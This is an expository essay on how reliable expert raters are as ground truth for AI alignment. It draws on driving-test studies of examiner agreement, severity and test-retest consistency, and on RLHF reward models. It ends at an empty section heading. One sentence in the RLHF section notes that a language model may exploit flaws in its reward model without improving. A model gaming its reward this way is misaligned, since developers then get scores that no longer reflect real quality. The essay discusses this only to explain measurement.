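# How reliable expert judgments of competent behavior are as targets for AI alignment

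## What driving examiners and AI raters do

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to behave as people intend, and much of it relies on human judgment. Developers have people score samples of a system's behavior, then use the scores to train the system or judge how good it is. The alignment target is the standard of behavior that training tries to make the system meet. Labels that developers treat as correct when they train or grade a model are called ground truth. Raters, meaning people who score any kind of behavior, provide much of it, and developers look for expert raters when the behavior takes skill to judge.

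Driver licensing has worked this way for much longer. To get a licence, a candidate must pass a road test, in which an examiner who doesn't know them watches them drive in traffic for about forty minutes and then passes or fails them. Researchers have put two examiners in one car, tested the same people twice within days, and compared test records with later crashes. Similar evidence about people who rate AI is newer.

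When experts score competent behavior in an open setting, do they agree with each other, would a second assessment give the same result, and do the scores predict the outcome that matters? How far can AI developers then rely on such scores as ground truth?

### A road test from start to result

Baughan and Sexton (2001), in *Driving Tests*, described the British test at the turn of the century. The examiner picked one of several set routes, watched for faults in 48 predefined categories, and graded each fault as dangerous, serious or merely a "driving" fault. A candidate failed for one dangerous or serious fault, or for more than 15 driving faults.

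That rule still holds, and the British government's page for learners, *Driving test faults and your result*, gives the same limits. The fault categories have hardly changed either. *Car driving test*, the current guidance for examiners from the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), has 47 fault headings, or 48 with the eyesight check. The drive itself has changed slightly. In *Making adjustments to the driving test* (2025), DVSA announced that from 24 November 2025 examiners would ask for three stops instead of four, and for an emergency stop in one test out of seven instead of one in three. Examiners can also now let the candidate drive independently, following a sat nav or road signs, for the whole test.

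In a typical driving test today, the examiner first checks the candidate's licence and asks them to read a number plate from 20 metres away. Candidates who can't read it fail immediately. After a question about vehicle safety, the candidate drives while the examiner sits in the front passenger seat with their own mirror. The test takes 38 to 40 minutes, at least 30 of them on the road. DVSA doesn't publish the route, according to *What happens during the test*, so candidates can't look it up beforehand. During the drive, the candidate parks, or pulls up on the right and reverses for two car lengths. The examiner gives directions and intervenes only for safety, and a wrong turning doesn't count as a fault.

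Under DVSA's *Guide to assessment and marking*, the examiner starts from a "defined outcome", meaning what a safe and competent driver would do at that point, and treats any departure from it as a possible fault. The examiner waits until the event is over before weighing it. Some slips are too small to record, such as turning the steering wheel while the car stands still. If a candidate pulling out of a junction looked but misjudged the distance of an approaching car, so that it had to slow down without any threat to safety, that is a driving fault. If the candidate didn't look properly, the fault is serious. If the candidate didn't look properly and the examiner had to act to prevent a collision, it is dangerous. The candidate can make exactly the same mistake in the serious and dangerous cases, and the grade then depends on whether a car happened to be coming.

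DVSA gives examiners questions to ask themselves in borderline cases. For a possible serious fault, the examiner imagines that the rest of the drive was perfect and asks whether this fault alone should fail the candidate. For a possible driving fault, they imagine that it is the sixteenth and ask whether they could justify a fail on it. Both questions require judgment, as does the rule that allows an examiner to treat a driving fault as serious if the candidate keeps repeating it.

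The examiner then records each fault under one heading, normally the one that matches its cause. DVSA's *Finding and recording faults on the digital test report* gives the example of a candidate who pulls up in a good place and brakes well but forgets the clutch and stalls. The examiner marks the clutch. But if the effect is more serious than the cause, the examiner marks the effect. Two examiners could easily put the same fault under different headings and still agree on the result, so how much they agree, even on a single drive, depends on whether we compare their headings or their results.

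At the end, the examiner announces the result and explains the faults. The result stands even if the candidate can prove that the examiner broke the law in conducting the test, though the candidate may then get a refund or a free retest. The examiner's judgment serves as ground truth because nobody has a better label with which to correct it.

DVSA tries to make its examiners interchangeable. It trains them to a uniform standard, and a supervisor sometimes rides along to watch them. Set routes should also help, though not every country uses them. According to the European Commission's road-safety guidance, Norway uses standard routes, as Britain does, while Swedish examiners choose their own and make sure that all the relevant traffic situations come up.

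### How AI developers use human scores

One use of raters' judgments is to train language models. A model that has learned only to predict text and then to imitate good examples may still give unhelpful, misleading or unsafe answers. Writing an ideal answer to every question is slow, and comparing two answers is much easier, so developers collect comparisons, as Liu, Shi and Sun explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). In one of their examples, a rater compares two models' answers to the question of who South Africa's president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, so it is good to check. The rater preferred the second, longer answer, but the label doesn't record whether this was because of the correct name, the caution or the length.

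From many such choices developers train a reward model, which then scores outputs in place of people. The usual assumption is that every response has a hidden quality score *r*, and that the chance of a rater preferring response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If the reward model gives two responses the same score, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%, and a gap of 3 to about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible. The formula uses only the gap between scores, so adding ten points to every response would not change these probabilities. A reward model can therefore rank two answers to a question, but it has no pass mark, unlike the driving test, which allows up to 15 driving faults.

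Developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. They add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because otherwise the language model may exploit flaws in the reward model without improving. With a reward model, developers don't need a person to rate every response. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, gives reasons to avoid doing so, calling human ratings "costly, slow, and inconsistent". A reward model addresses the cost and the slowness, but it still learns from inconsistent ratings. A large number of ratings can average out some of the noise, but not a bias that the raters share.

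Human scores are also used to evaluate finished models. For *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of economically valuable work, Patwardhan and colleagues recruited experts from the relevant occupations. Each expert received a request and its reference files, then ranked two or more unlabeled pieces of work. A single comparison took over an hour on average. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, evaluators make a judgment closer to a driving examiner's, deciding whether the AI's work would be accepted.

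An hour of an expert's time per comparison is expensive, so developers build automated graders, usually language models, and check them against human judgments. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, three experts who don't know which model produced a piece of work grade it with a rubric, a set of written rules for what to observe and how to score it. They mark each criterion pass or fail and write down why, and the researchers compare the automated grader's verdicts with theirs. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three people with experience of grading in business schools also write their own rubrics, and they see the automated rubric and grade only after they have graded the answers. This is a sensible precaution, since a rater who has seen the automated grade may drift toward it. Still, if agreement with experts is the test, an automated grader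 would score lower for being right where the experts were wrong.

The examiner and these raters all see a sample of behavior, apply a standard to it and give a score. The examiner sees one drive on one route, while the expert in *GDPval* sees a finished document but not how the model produced it. The standard may be in a long official guide, in a rubric, or only in the rater's head. People then use the score to judge much more than the sample, such as how this person will drive for years or how a model will answer questions that no rater ever saw.

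### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which scores are free from measurement error. According to the European Commission's guidance, a candidate who takes a reliable test twice should get about the same score both times. Validity is whether the score measures the right thing, which for a road test means competence and the tendency to drive safely. One kind, predictive validity, is how well a score predicts a relevant later outcome, such as crashes.

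A test can easily be reliable without being valid. If a licensing office dropped the drive and kept only the eyesight check, in which candidates read a number plate from 20 metres, any two examiners would agree on nearly every candidate, and nearly every candidate would get the same result a week later. But the office would license people who had never driven. Similarly, AI raters who counted the words in each answer and preferred the longer one would nearly always agree, but their ratings wouldn't measure which answer was better.

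Baughan and Sexton point out that if a driving test had no reliability at all for the people who take it, its results could reveal nothing about their competence and would give no grounds for granting or refusing a licence. They add that such a test might still make the roads safer. Most people who fail practise more and try again, so Baughan and Sexton see the test's main function as getting learners to practise before they drive alone. A test could do that even if its results for individuals near the borderline were close to random, provided that it reliably failed people who took it much too early. This argument justifies having a test, but it doesn't justify treating a single result as a fact about a single driver. Developers make that kind of assumption about each case when they treat a score as ground truth.

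Reliability includes both interrater reliability, which is how closely two raters' scores of the same performance correspond, and test-retest agreement, which is the share of candidates who get the same result when they take the test twice. Two examiners in the same car may agree completely that a driver failed on Tuesday, but that driver may deserve to pass on Thursday.

### Percent agreement, correlation and kappa

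The simplest measure of agreement between raters is percent agreement, the share of cases in which two raters give the same score. It is easy to understand, but it can seem more impressive than it is.

Correlation measures whether two sets of scores on a scale rise and fall together, and it runs from −1 to 1. It ignores any constant difference between them. If one examiner always records exactly five more driving faults than another, their counts correlate at 1, yet a driver who gets 12 faults from the lenient examiner would get 17 from the strict one and fail. A rater's tendency to score everyone lower or higher than other raters do is called severity. Differences in severity can be large. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), one automated grader's marks correlated at 0.74 with those of teaching assistants but were about 41 points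 lower out of 100.

Kappa corrects percent agreement for luck. The formula is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

so that 0 means no more agreement than chance would give and 1 means perfect agreement. An invented example shows why anyone would bother. Two examiners watch the same 100 drivers. Each passes 90, and they agree on 84.

| | Examiner B passes | Examiner B fails | Total |
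|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner A passes | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Examiner A fails | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The examiners' 84% agreement is only two percentage points higher than chance would produce. If each had passed 90% of drivers at random, both would have passed a given driver 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both would have failed the driver 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, which makes 82% agreement. Kappa is therefore (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.11. In the table, each examiner failed ten drivers, but only two drivers were failed by both, compared with the one expected by chance.

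Kappa is also hard to interpret without the pass rate, because it depends heavily on how common passes are. In Great Britain, 48 of every 100 road tests ended in a fail in June 2026, according to DVSA's *Driving test marking, faults and results*. If the two invented examiners each passed 52 drivers out of 100 and again agreed on 84, chance agreement would be only about 50%, and kappa would be 0.68. When fails are rare, kappa depends on a few cases. One more shared fail in the table, with the totals unchanged, would double kappa to 0.22.

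For marks on a scale, plain kappa counts a near miss as a complete disagreement, while weighted kappa gives partial credit for it. In *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026), one AI model's marks matched an examiner's exactly in 28.5% of 291 pairs, came within one mark in 88.7%, and correlated with them at 0.63. For the same pairs, plain kappa was 0.16 and a weighted kappa was 0.60.

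## How closely examiners agree on the same drive

While developing a new road test, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) measured agreement directly by putting two examiners in one car to find out how reliable the old test was. *The California Driver Performance Evaluation Project* (Shumaker, 1994) reports the results from six field offices, which DMV researchers picked from 30 because their scores and fail rates were close to average.

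Each office manager chose two examiners. One sat in front and decided whether the driver got a licence, while the other sat in the back and scored the same drive for the researchers. Both examiners started from 100 and took off points for errors, and a driver who lost more than 30 points failed. An error bad enough to end the test, such as hitting something, disqualified the driver whatever the score. The examiners had a day's training before the study, where they were told to score independently.

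Across 284 drivers, the two examiners' scores for the same drive correlated at 0.69. The correlation ranged from 0.52 in the Fullerton office to 0.80 in Westminster, and chance would rarely produce differences that large between offices (p = 0.003). On one of Fullerton's two routes, the correlation was only 0.38. Shumaker called the test's reliability "respectable" and noted that Ratz had also found 0.69 for California's road test in 1978.

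The scores had a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of about 13 points. If they roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.69 means that two examiners who watched the same drive typically gave scores about eight points apart. The average score was 76 and the pass mark was 70, so the typical gap between two examiners was a little larger than the six points between the average score and the pass mark.

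### Passing, failing and disqualification

When Shumaker compared only passes and fails, the correlation between examiners dropped to 0.55. This looks worse, but much of the drop comes from throwing information away. Two examiners who give a driver 71 and 69 nearly agree on the score and completely disagree on the result. For bell-shaped scores that correlate at *r*, cutting both scales at the midpoint leaves a correlation of

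(2/π) × arcsin(*r*)

which for 0.69 is about 0.48. California's pass mark wasn't at the midpoint and its scores weren't perfectly bell-shaped, so this is only a rough guide. Still, 0.55 is no lower than we should expect from examiners whose scores correlate at 0.69.

Shumaker had another reason to suspect that 0.55 was too low. The reliability analysis needed completed score sheets, so it excluded drivers whom an examiner had disqualified, since they had no total score. These drivers made up half of all the fails in the study (292 of 586). They had also made the worst errors, which should be the easiest for two examiners to agree on, so excluding them would remove many of the clearest agreements.

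Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose two examiners watch 100 completed drives and each fails 24, matching the actual fail rate without disqualifications. Now add 20 drivers whom at least one examiner would disqualify. Kappa and the pass/fail correlation are equal when both examiners fail the same share of drivers.

| | Both pass | Examiners split | Both fail | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
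| Completed drives only | 68 | 16 | 16 | 0.56 |
| Add 20 drivers whom both disqualify | 68 | 16 | 36 | 0.71 |
| Add 10 whom both disqualify and 10 on whom they split | 68 | 26 | 26 | 0.51 |

Shumaker's explanation works only if the examiners mostly agreed about disqualifications. But Shumaker mentions drivers whom the front-seat examiner passed and the back-seat examiner would have disqualified, which is about as badly as two examiners can disagree. These drivers dropped out of the analysis too, and without knowing how many there were, we can't tell whether 0.55 is too low or too high.

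### Norway, Belgium and Britain

Bjørnskau (2003), in *Stryk eller stå* ("Fail or pass"), analysed a similar experiment in Norway, with less reassuring results. In autumn 2002 the public roads administration brought 90 candidates and 12 examiners from Oslo and three smaller towns to a single route around the town of Moss. Again, one examiner sat in front and decided the result while another scored from the back seat.

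| | Back-seat examiner passes | Back-seat examiner fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-seat examiner passes | 42 | 14 | 56 |
| Front-seat examiner fails | 11 | 23 | 34 |
| Total | 53 | 37 | 90 |

The examiners disagreed on 25 of the 90 candidates (28%), whose results therefore depended on which examiner sat in front. Kappa was 0.42. At least one examiner failed 48 of the candidates, but both examiners failed only 23. The overall pass rates were still similar, at 62% for the front-seat examiners and 59% for the back-seat examiners, because the disagreements went in both directions and nearly cancelled out.

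The examiners' records of faults also differed. Bjørnskau used an index that counts a minor fault as 1, a larger one as 2 and a serious one as 5, and subtracts 1 for each thing the candidate did unusually well. The two examiners' totals correlated at 0.62 and differed by 9.7 on average, the equivalent of about ten minor faults. One candidate scored 79 with one examiner and 41 with the other. Bjørnskau concluded that the test wasn't reliable enough, noting that university examiners who mark the same exam papers generally agree somewhat better.

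A 2003 Belgian study by Akinwuntan and colleagues gave 27 stroke survivors a road test of 45 to 60 minutes. The overall intraclass correlation between raters was 0.62. An intraclass correlation is similar to an ordinary correlation, except that the common versions also fall when one rater is consistently stricter than another. The figure is very rough because the study had only 27 drivers. If we treat it as an ordinary correlation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.8.

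Small samples are normal in this research. *Standardized on-road tests assessing fitness-to-drive in people with cognitive impairments*, by Bellagamba, Vionnet and colleagues, reviews 18 studies of 12 road tests, including the Belgian one. The studies had an average of 66 participants. Most of the tests had reasonable reported reliability. But when the reviewers graded the evidence for each measured property of each test, none of the 30 grades were high, four were moderate, five were low and 21 were very low, partly because the samples were so small. The reviewers also excluded tests for a first licence, so their review can't show how well ordinary examiners agree.

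The British researchers Baughan and Sexton were much more positive. They wrote that check tests, in which two examiners ride in the same car, show "very high levels of agreement" on the result, and they used this to argue that inconsistent results are mainly due to the candidates. But they gave no percentage or kappa, so it's hard to know how much to rely on the claim.

### Why the figures differ so much

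The range is even wider than these studies suggest. For one drive test that California DMV (2020) describes, interrater reliability was 0.28, which the department considered inadequate. Agreement was much higher on a Michigan test for students who had just finished driver education. In *Development and Evaluation of an Observational Measure to Evaluate In-Car Performance*, Rudisill (1984) had pairs of raters score 30 students on two drives each, and the raters' total scores correlated at 0.86 on one drive and 0.83 on the other.

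| Study | Drivers | Agreement on scores | Agreement on pass or fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudisill, Michigan | 30 | 0.86 and 0.83 | – |
| Shumaker, California | 284 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Bjørnskau, Norway | 90 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Akinwuntan and colleagues, Belgium | 27 | 0.62 (intraclass) | – |
| Baughan and Sexton, Britain | – | – | "very high" |

Some of the difference in agreement may be due to chance. With 90 candidates, the confidence interval around the Norwegian score correlation runs from about 0.47 to 0.73, which includes California's 0.69. The Norwegian kappa is even less certain. We therefore can't confidently say that Norwegian examiners agreed less than Californian ones. The gap between either group and Rudisill's raters is harder to attribute to chance.

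Training is the most likely explanation for Rudisill's high figures. His raters trained for 26 hours over four days, mostly on one route. They studied slides of it, traced it on a map, and learned the directions word for word. They also rated practice drivers in pairs, and discussed each stretch of road afterwards to work out why their ratings differed. On the real drives, they knew exactly where to watch the driver and where to stop watching and write. Four of the six trainees had only just finished a course in teaching people to drive. The Norwegian examiners had years of professional experience, but they came from different offices and followed their usual procedures on a route they shared only for the experiment.

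But even Rudisill's raters agreed much less about the parts than about the total. The correlations were 0.67 and 0.79 for how well a student searched the road for hazards, and only 0.49 and 0.54 for the part of the test on signs. A total adds up many small judgments, so some of the disagreements cancel out. Someone who wants to know what a driver did wrong, and not just how well they drove overall, has to rely on the less consistent scores for the parts.

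If examiners from the same office develop shared habits, they should agree more often with each other than with examiners from other offices. In Moss, examiners from the same office agreed on the result for 78% of candidates, compared with 71% for examiners from different offices. But only 18 candidates had two examiners from the same office, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Agreement can also be too high because the raters aren't independent. In a small car, each rater can notice when the other starts writing. If the examiner in front grabs the wheel, the one in the back knows something serious has happened. Shumaker's examiners were told to score independently, but the front-seat examiner collected both sets of score sheets and stapled them together, and so could have compared them. Rudisill watched his raters during training and then assumed they worked independently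 on the real drives. British check tests may have a bigger problem, because if the second examiner is a supervisor checking the first, neither is entirely free to disagree.

Then there is the mix of drivers. A correlation depends on how much the drivers differ, as well as on how careful the examiners are. In simple terms,

reliability = variance in real performance / (variance in real performance + variance from examiners' errors)

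A reliability of 0.69 means that real differences between drivers make up 69% of the variance in scores and examiners' errors the other 31%. If the same examiners made errors of the same size at an office where the real variance was half as large, reliability would fall to 0.345 / (0.345 + 0.31), or 0.53. This may partly explain the 0.28 in California. The average score on that test was 84 out of 100, so perhaps most of the drivers were bunched near the top.

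The spread of drivers' scores doesn't explain the differences in agreement between Shumaker's offices. Westminster's examiners had the highest correlation (0.80), and its drivers' scores had a standard deviation of about 11 points. Oxnard's standard deviation was about 17, which should have made agreement look better, but its examiners correlated at only 0.54. The individual examiners probably matter here, because each office had only two, and one with unusual habits could lower the office's figure.

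The very high agreement claimed for British examiners may also be partly due to what makes candidates fail there. According to Baughan and Sexton, fewer than one candidate in 200 failed for having too many driving faults. Nearly everyone else who failed had committed at least one serious or dangerous fault. So British examiners could disagree a good deal about small faults without changing the result. In Shumaker's reliability analysis, by contrast, the fails that remained were all on points. If Shumaker was right that the worst errors are the easiest to agree on, examiners should agree more about results when the test depends on those errors.

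### Strict and lenient examiners

Correlations ignore differences in severity, which may matter more to a candidate near the pass mark.

California's 1995 pilot of its redesigned road test seems to show that some examiners were much more severe than others. In *An Evaluation of the Validity of California's Driving Performance Evaluation Road Test*, Romanowicz and Hagge (1995) reported fail rates for two examiners in each of three offices. They compared new drivers with two groups renewing a licence: people with good records, who had received a letter of congratulations, and people who had to take a written test.

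| Office | New drivers | Renewals with good records | Renewals with a written test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fullerton | 69.9% and 53.4% | 15.6% and 23.3% | 39.2% and 28.1% |
| West Covina | 52.6% and 71.2% | 8.4% and 30.4% | 24.1% and 27.5% |
| Westminster | 33.8% and 48.5% | 8.2% and 10.9% | 19.2% and 11.6% |

In every office, one examiner's failure rate for new drivers was 15 to 19 percentage points higher than the other's. Each examiner tested at least 249 new drivers, so chance is unlikely to explain the gaps. All six examiners failed new drivers more often than either group of renewals, so they could tell beginners from experienced drivers even if they disagreed about how well a driver must perform to pass.

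Different fail rates within an office don't necessarily mean that the two examiners disagreed, since they tested different people, who weren't assigned at random. Each examiner was supposed to take the next person in line from a given group, but staff said afterwards that the technicians at the counter had picked willing drivers and sent them to the examiners. If the technicians tended to send weaker drivers to one examiner, that examiner would have a higher fail rate without being any stricter.

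Shumaker's study avoided this problem because both examiners scored the same drivers, and the gaps were much smaller. In the same three offices, the two examiners' fail rates differed by 3, 8 and 2 percentage points. The largest gap in any of the six offices was 11 points, in San Jose. Taken together, the differences weren't statistically significant. Shumaker's test treated the two examiners' results as if they came from separate groups of drivers, which makes it less likely to detect a small but consistent difference. But it would be unlikely to miss gaps as large as those in the pilot.

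Shumaker's results don't show that the pilot's gaps came from the drivers and not the examiners, because Shumaker's examiners knew that a colleague was scoring the same drive and that headquarters would compare their scores. An examiner who is unusually lenient or harsh when alone may well move toward the middle with a colleague in the back seat. The examiners also seem to have become stricter during the study. Their offices had failed 32% of drivers beforehand, but the front-seat examiners failed 44% on the first drive.

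Examiners can also affect how people drive. Smith, Christmas and colleagues (2025), in *Equality in the driving test*, interviewed British learners, instructors and examiners about why men pass the road test more often than women. One of their hypotheses is that women are more likely to notice an examiner's manner and start worrying about how they are doing. If so, an examiner who makes people nervous would fail more of them even while marking fairly. A second examiner in the back seat wouldn't detect this, because both would see the same nervous driving.

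The Norwegian results further complicate the idea of a strict examiner, because two examiners can apparently differ widely on which faults are worth recording and still largely agree on who should pass. One of the 12 examiners in Moss gave candidates an average of about 30 on the fault index, in both the front seat and the back, while another gave about 17 in both. Each passed exactly 8 of 15 candidates. More generally, examiners with longer experience recorded fewer faults but weren't significantly more likely to pass people. Bjørnskau suggests that they rely more on an overall judgment and less on ticking boxes.

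### Estimating severity

To separate strict examiners from weak drivers, researchers often use the many-facet Rasch model. It treats the driver, the route and the examiner as separate influences, or facets, on the result. For a test that people pass or fail, it is

ln(P(pass) / P(fail)) = driver's ability − route's difficulty − examiner's severity

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of passing. The model uses the same curve as a reward model. A driver who has a 73% chance of passing with an average examiner would have a 50% chance with an examiner whose severity is 1 higher. For scores with several levels, the model adds a term for how hard it is to get from each level to the next. McManus and colleagues used the model in 2006 to estimate how strict the examiners were in a British clinical exam for doctors, in which two examiners mark each candidate at every station.

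We can roughly test the model on two examiners in West Covina. One failed 52.6% of new drivers, which makes the odds of failing 1.11 to 1. The other failed 71.2%, or 2.47 to 1. If their drivers were equally good, the second examiner was stricter by ln(2.47 / 1.11), or 0.80. The model assumes that this gap is the same for all drivers, so it should also predict the second examiner's results for other groups. The first examiner failed 8.4% of renewing drivers with good records, so the model predicts that the second would fail about 17%, but the second failed 30.4%. For renewals with a written test, the model predicts about 41%, but the second examiner failed 27.5%.

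So a single severity number for each examiner doesn't fit the results. The second examiner was much harsher than predicted on one group of experienced drivers and more lenient than predicted on the other. In Fullerton, the examiner who failed more of the new drivers failed fewer of the renewing drivers with good records. The examiners may have been strict about different things, or the technicians may have sent them different kinds of drivers, in which case we haven't measured severity.

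No formula can separate an examiner's harshness from the drivers' skill when each examiner sees only their own drivers. A 70% failure rate could come from a harsh examiner with average drivers or an average examiner with bad drivers. The data must include some overlap, such as drivers whom two examiners both score, so that the model can compare those examiners directly. If A and B share some drivers, and B and C share others, the model can also compare A with C through B.

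Shumaker's design had this overlap within each office but not between offices. Average scores ranged from 69 in San Jose to 82 in Fullerton, and Shumaker couldn't say how much of that difference came from the drivers and how much from the examiners. The Norwegian experiment was better suited to this question because it mixed examiners from all the offices.

The model assumes that an examiner is equally strict with everyone, which may be wrong even when overlap is good. In Moss, male examiners passed 68% of the men and 56% of the women, while female examiners passed 52% of the men and 63% of the women. These differences were not statistically significant, and the study had only 12 examiners. But if the pattern is real, no single severity score could describe either group of examiners, and adjusting for average severity would not remove the unfairness.

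### Agreement is not accuracy

The Rasch model compares examiners only with each other, so it can't detect when all of them are too lenient or overlook the same mistake. To detect that, we would need to know how well people actually drove.

Rudisill appears to have had this information. He tested whether observed scores matched "true" driver performance scores, and reported coefficients of 0.957, 0.937 and 0.730. These look like measures of accuracy, but they aren't. In the theory of testing, a true score is roughly the average score that a person would get if we could repeat the same kind of measurement over and over. Rudisill had no separate record of how the students drove. He estimated the true scores' variance from the raters' own scores, using

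reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

The calculation compares how much the students differed from each other with how inconsistent their scores were across test items and drives. For the highest coefficient, the variation between students was 6.084 and the inconsistency was 0.261, which gives (6.084 − 0.261) / 6.084, or 0.957. This assumes that we care only about these test items and these two drives. When Rudisill treated them as samples from the many items and drives he could have used, the coefficient for the same ratings was 0.730.

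Suppose that all of Rudisill's raters counted any slight head movement as a blind spot check. They would agree with each other and repeat the mistake on the next drive, so it would become part of the "true" score. Adding more raters with the same training wouldn't reveal the mistake, but a camera pointed at the student's eyes might.

Rudisill reports that a later study found the test valid when judged against the Driver Performance Measurement, an older test from Michigan State University that also relied on trained observers in the car. He had partly modelled his own rating form on that test. Agreement between the two is some evidence of validity, because the comparison would probably reveal an error peculiar to one of them, but it would not reveal an error they share.

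Disagreement, by contrast, sets a minimum error rate. If there is a right answer about whether a candidate should pass, one of the two examiners must be wrong whenever they disagree. In Moss they disagreed on 25 candidates, so at least 25 of the 180 judgments were wrong, or about 14%. The error rate is that low only if the examiners were right about all 65 candidates on whom they agreed.

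## Why the same driver can pass one test and fail the next

Two examiners in one car see the same drive, so we can't infer from their agreement how the driver would have done on another day. Researchers have to test the same people twice to find that out.

Britain's Transport Research Laboratory tested the same learners twice at 20 test centres in November and December 1998. The 366 volunteers had already booked a road test and agreed to take another a few days later. The extra test was free and had a different examiner, and a pass on either test earned a licence (de Winter and Kovácsová, 2016, *How science informs engineering, education, and enforcement*). Nobody told the candidates how they had done until they had finished both tests, and the second examiner didn't know the first result. Candidates who knew they had passed would have had little reason to concentrate the second time, and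 those who knew what they had done wrong could have practised it.

Baughan and Sexton give the results:

| | Passed second test | Failed second test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed first test | 80 | 57 | 137 |
| Failed first test | 75 | 154 | 229 |
| Total | 155 | 211 | 366 |

Only 64% of the candidates got the same result twice, while 20% failed and then passed, and 16% passed and then failed. Since 37% passed the first test and 42% passed the second, the results would match by chance for (0.37 × 0.42) + (0.63 × 0.58), or about 52% of candidates. Kappa is therefore (0.64 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.15 to 0.35.

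Of the candidates who passed the first test, 58% passed the second a few days later, compared with 33% of those who had failed the first. The first result therefore had some predictive value, but about four in ten of the candidates who passed the first test failed the second. The pass rate on each test was only about 40%, but 58% of candidates passed at least one of the two and got a licence.

### Candidates on the borderline

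Baughan and Sexton think that the candidates caused most of the inconsistency. They note that two British examiners nearly always agree in check tests, and argue that many learners take the test when only their best driving would earn a pass. De Winter and Kovácsová add that very poor drivers don't usually book a test, because they know they need more practice. The people who take the test are therefore fairly similar, which always makes it hard for a test to separate them consistently.

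To show how much inconsistency this could produce, Baughan and Sexton use a simple model in which a candidate makes serious faults at random, at a steady average rate. The number of faults in a test then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of how often independent random events happen in a fixed period. If a candidate makes *m* serious faults per test on average, and one is enough to fail, the chance of passing is

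p = e^(−m)

and the chance of getting the same result twice is the chance of two passes plus the chance of two fails:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

A candidate who averages half a serious fault per test passes 61% of the time. Two passes then have a probability of 0.37 and two fails 0.15, so the results match only 52% of the time. A much worse candidate, who averages three serious faults, passes just 5% of the time and gets the same result twice about 90% of the time. Baughan and Sexton also calculated what would happen if it took two faults to fail:

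| Average faults per test | Same result twice, if one fault fails | Same result twice, if two faults fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 83% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 84% |
| 1 | 53% | 61% |
| 2 | 77% | 52% |
| 3 | 90% | 68% |
| 4 | 96% | 83% |

In this model, the candidates are exactly as good on both tests, and only the timing of their faults differs.

Requiring two faults for a fail moves the uncertainty to weaker drivers. When one fault is enough to fail, results are least predictable for candidates who average about 0.7 faults per test. When it takes two, they are least predictable for those who average about 1.7. To make results more predictable on both sides of the pass mark, examiners need to see more of each person's driving. If the drive were four times as long and candidates failed on their fifth serious fault, a driver who now averages half a fault per test would pass 95% of the time instead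 of 61%, and one who averages two would pass 10% of the time instead of 14%. The better driver would get the same result on two tests 90% of the time, up from 52%.

It would be hard to persuade people to accept a two-and-a-half-hour road test, so Baughan and Sexton also suggest counting smaller faults, which are more frequent. When the 366 candidates took their tests, Britain had no limit on these smaller faults, known as driving faults. It introduced one in May 1999, but the limit of 16 fails so few people that it can hardly have made results more consistent.

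We can also use the model to estimate how much the candidates' chances of passing varied. If every candidate had a 40% chance, only 52% would have got the same result twice. For 64% to do so, their chances must have varied, with a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points. For example, the figures fit if half the candidates had a 64% chance of passing any given test and the other half had a 16% chance. The weaker half would usually fail, but if they kept rebooking without getting any better, 58% of them would pass within five attempts.

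This calculation works equally well if the examiners are unpredictable instead of the candidates. A candidate could have a 64% chance of passing because they make a serious fault on about one drive in three, or because about one examiner in three would fail them for the way they always drive. Baughan and Sexton present the model's percentages as the highest agreement possible if nothing besides the candidates' driving is unreliable. So the model shows only that the candidates could have caused the inconsistency.

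### Separating drivers from examiners

A retest changes the examiner, the traffic and the candidate's state of mind, and it may also change the route and the weather. *Consistency of driving performance at the time of the L-test* (Baughan and Simpson, 1999), an earlier paper on the same study, lists variations in test events and conditions among the possible causes of unreliability. De Winter and Kovácsová mention that examiners get tired and distracted too.

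To separate these causes, researchers have to hold some of them constant. If two examiners watch the same drive, any difference in their scores comes from the examiners. If one examiner scores the same film of a drive twice, months apart, any change comes from that examiner.

Sturzbecher, Luniak and Mörl (2016), in *Revision zur optimierten Praktischen Fahrerlaubnisprüfung*, used both methods on a redesigned German road test with an electronic score sheet. Pairs of examiners rode along on 55 tests in real traffic, 15 of them mock tests for learners near the end of their training, and agreed every time on whether the driver should pass. The true rate of disagreement is therefore probably below about 5%. If British examiners are as consistent, disagreements between them could explain only a small part of the 36% of results that changed, and Baughan and Sexton must be largely right.

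But the two Norwegian examiners in Moss disagreed on 28% of candidates after watching the same drive, not far below 36%. If British examiners were more like the Norwegian ones, they could have caused much of the inconsistency.

The German results are also less clear because they come from filmed drives. Examiners scored three films at the beginning, middle and end of a four-and-a-half-month trial. They agreed poorly on how well candidates handled tasks such as junctions and roundabouts, with scores of 0.33 to 0.38 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for any number of raters. Yet each examiner's own ratings were moderately or highly stable over time. This suggests that examiners have steady habits that differ from their colleagues', so having the same examiner score a drive twice would miss much of the disagreement between examiners.

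Sturzbecher and colleagues blame some of the disagreement on the films. The examiners didn't know the routes, couldn't feel the steering or the changes in speed, and saw less of the driving instructor's reactions. On a real German test, the instructor's reaction can alert an examiner that something has happened. When two examiners are in the car, it can alert both, which may be one reason they agreed so well there.

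### Splitting up California's scores

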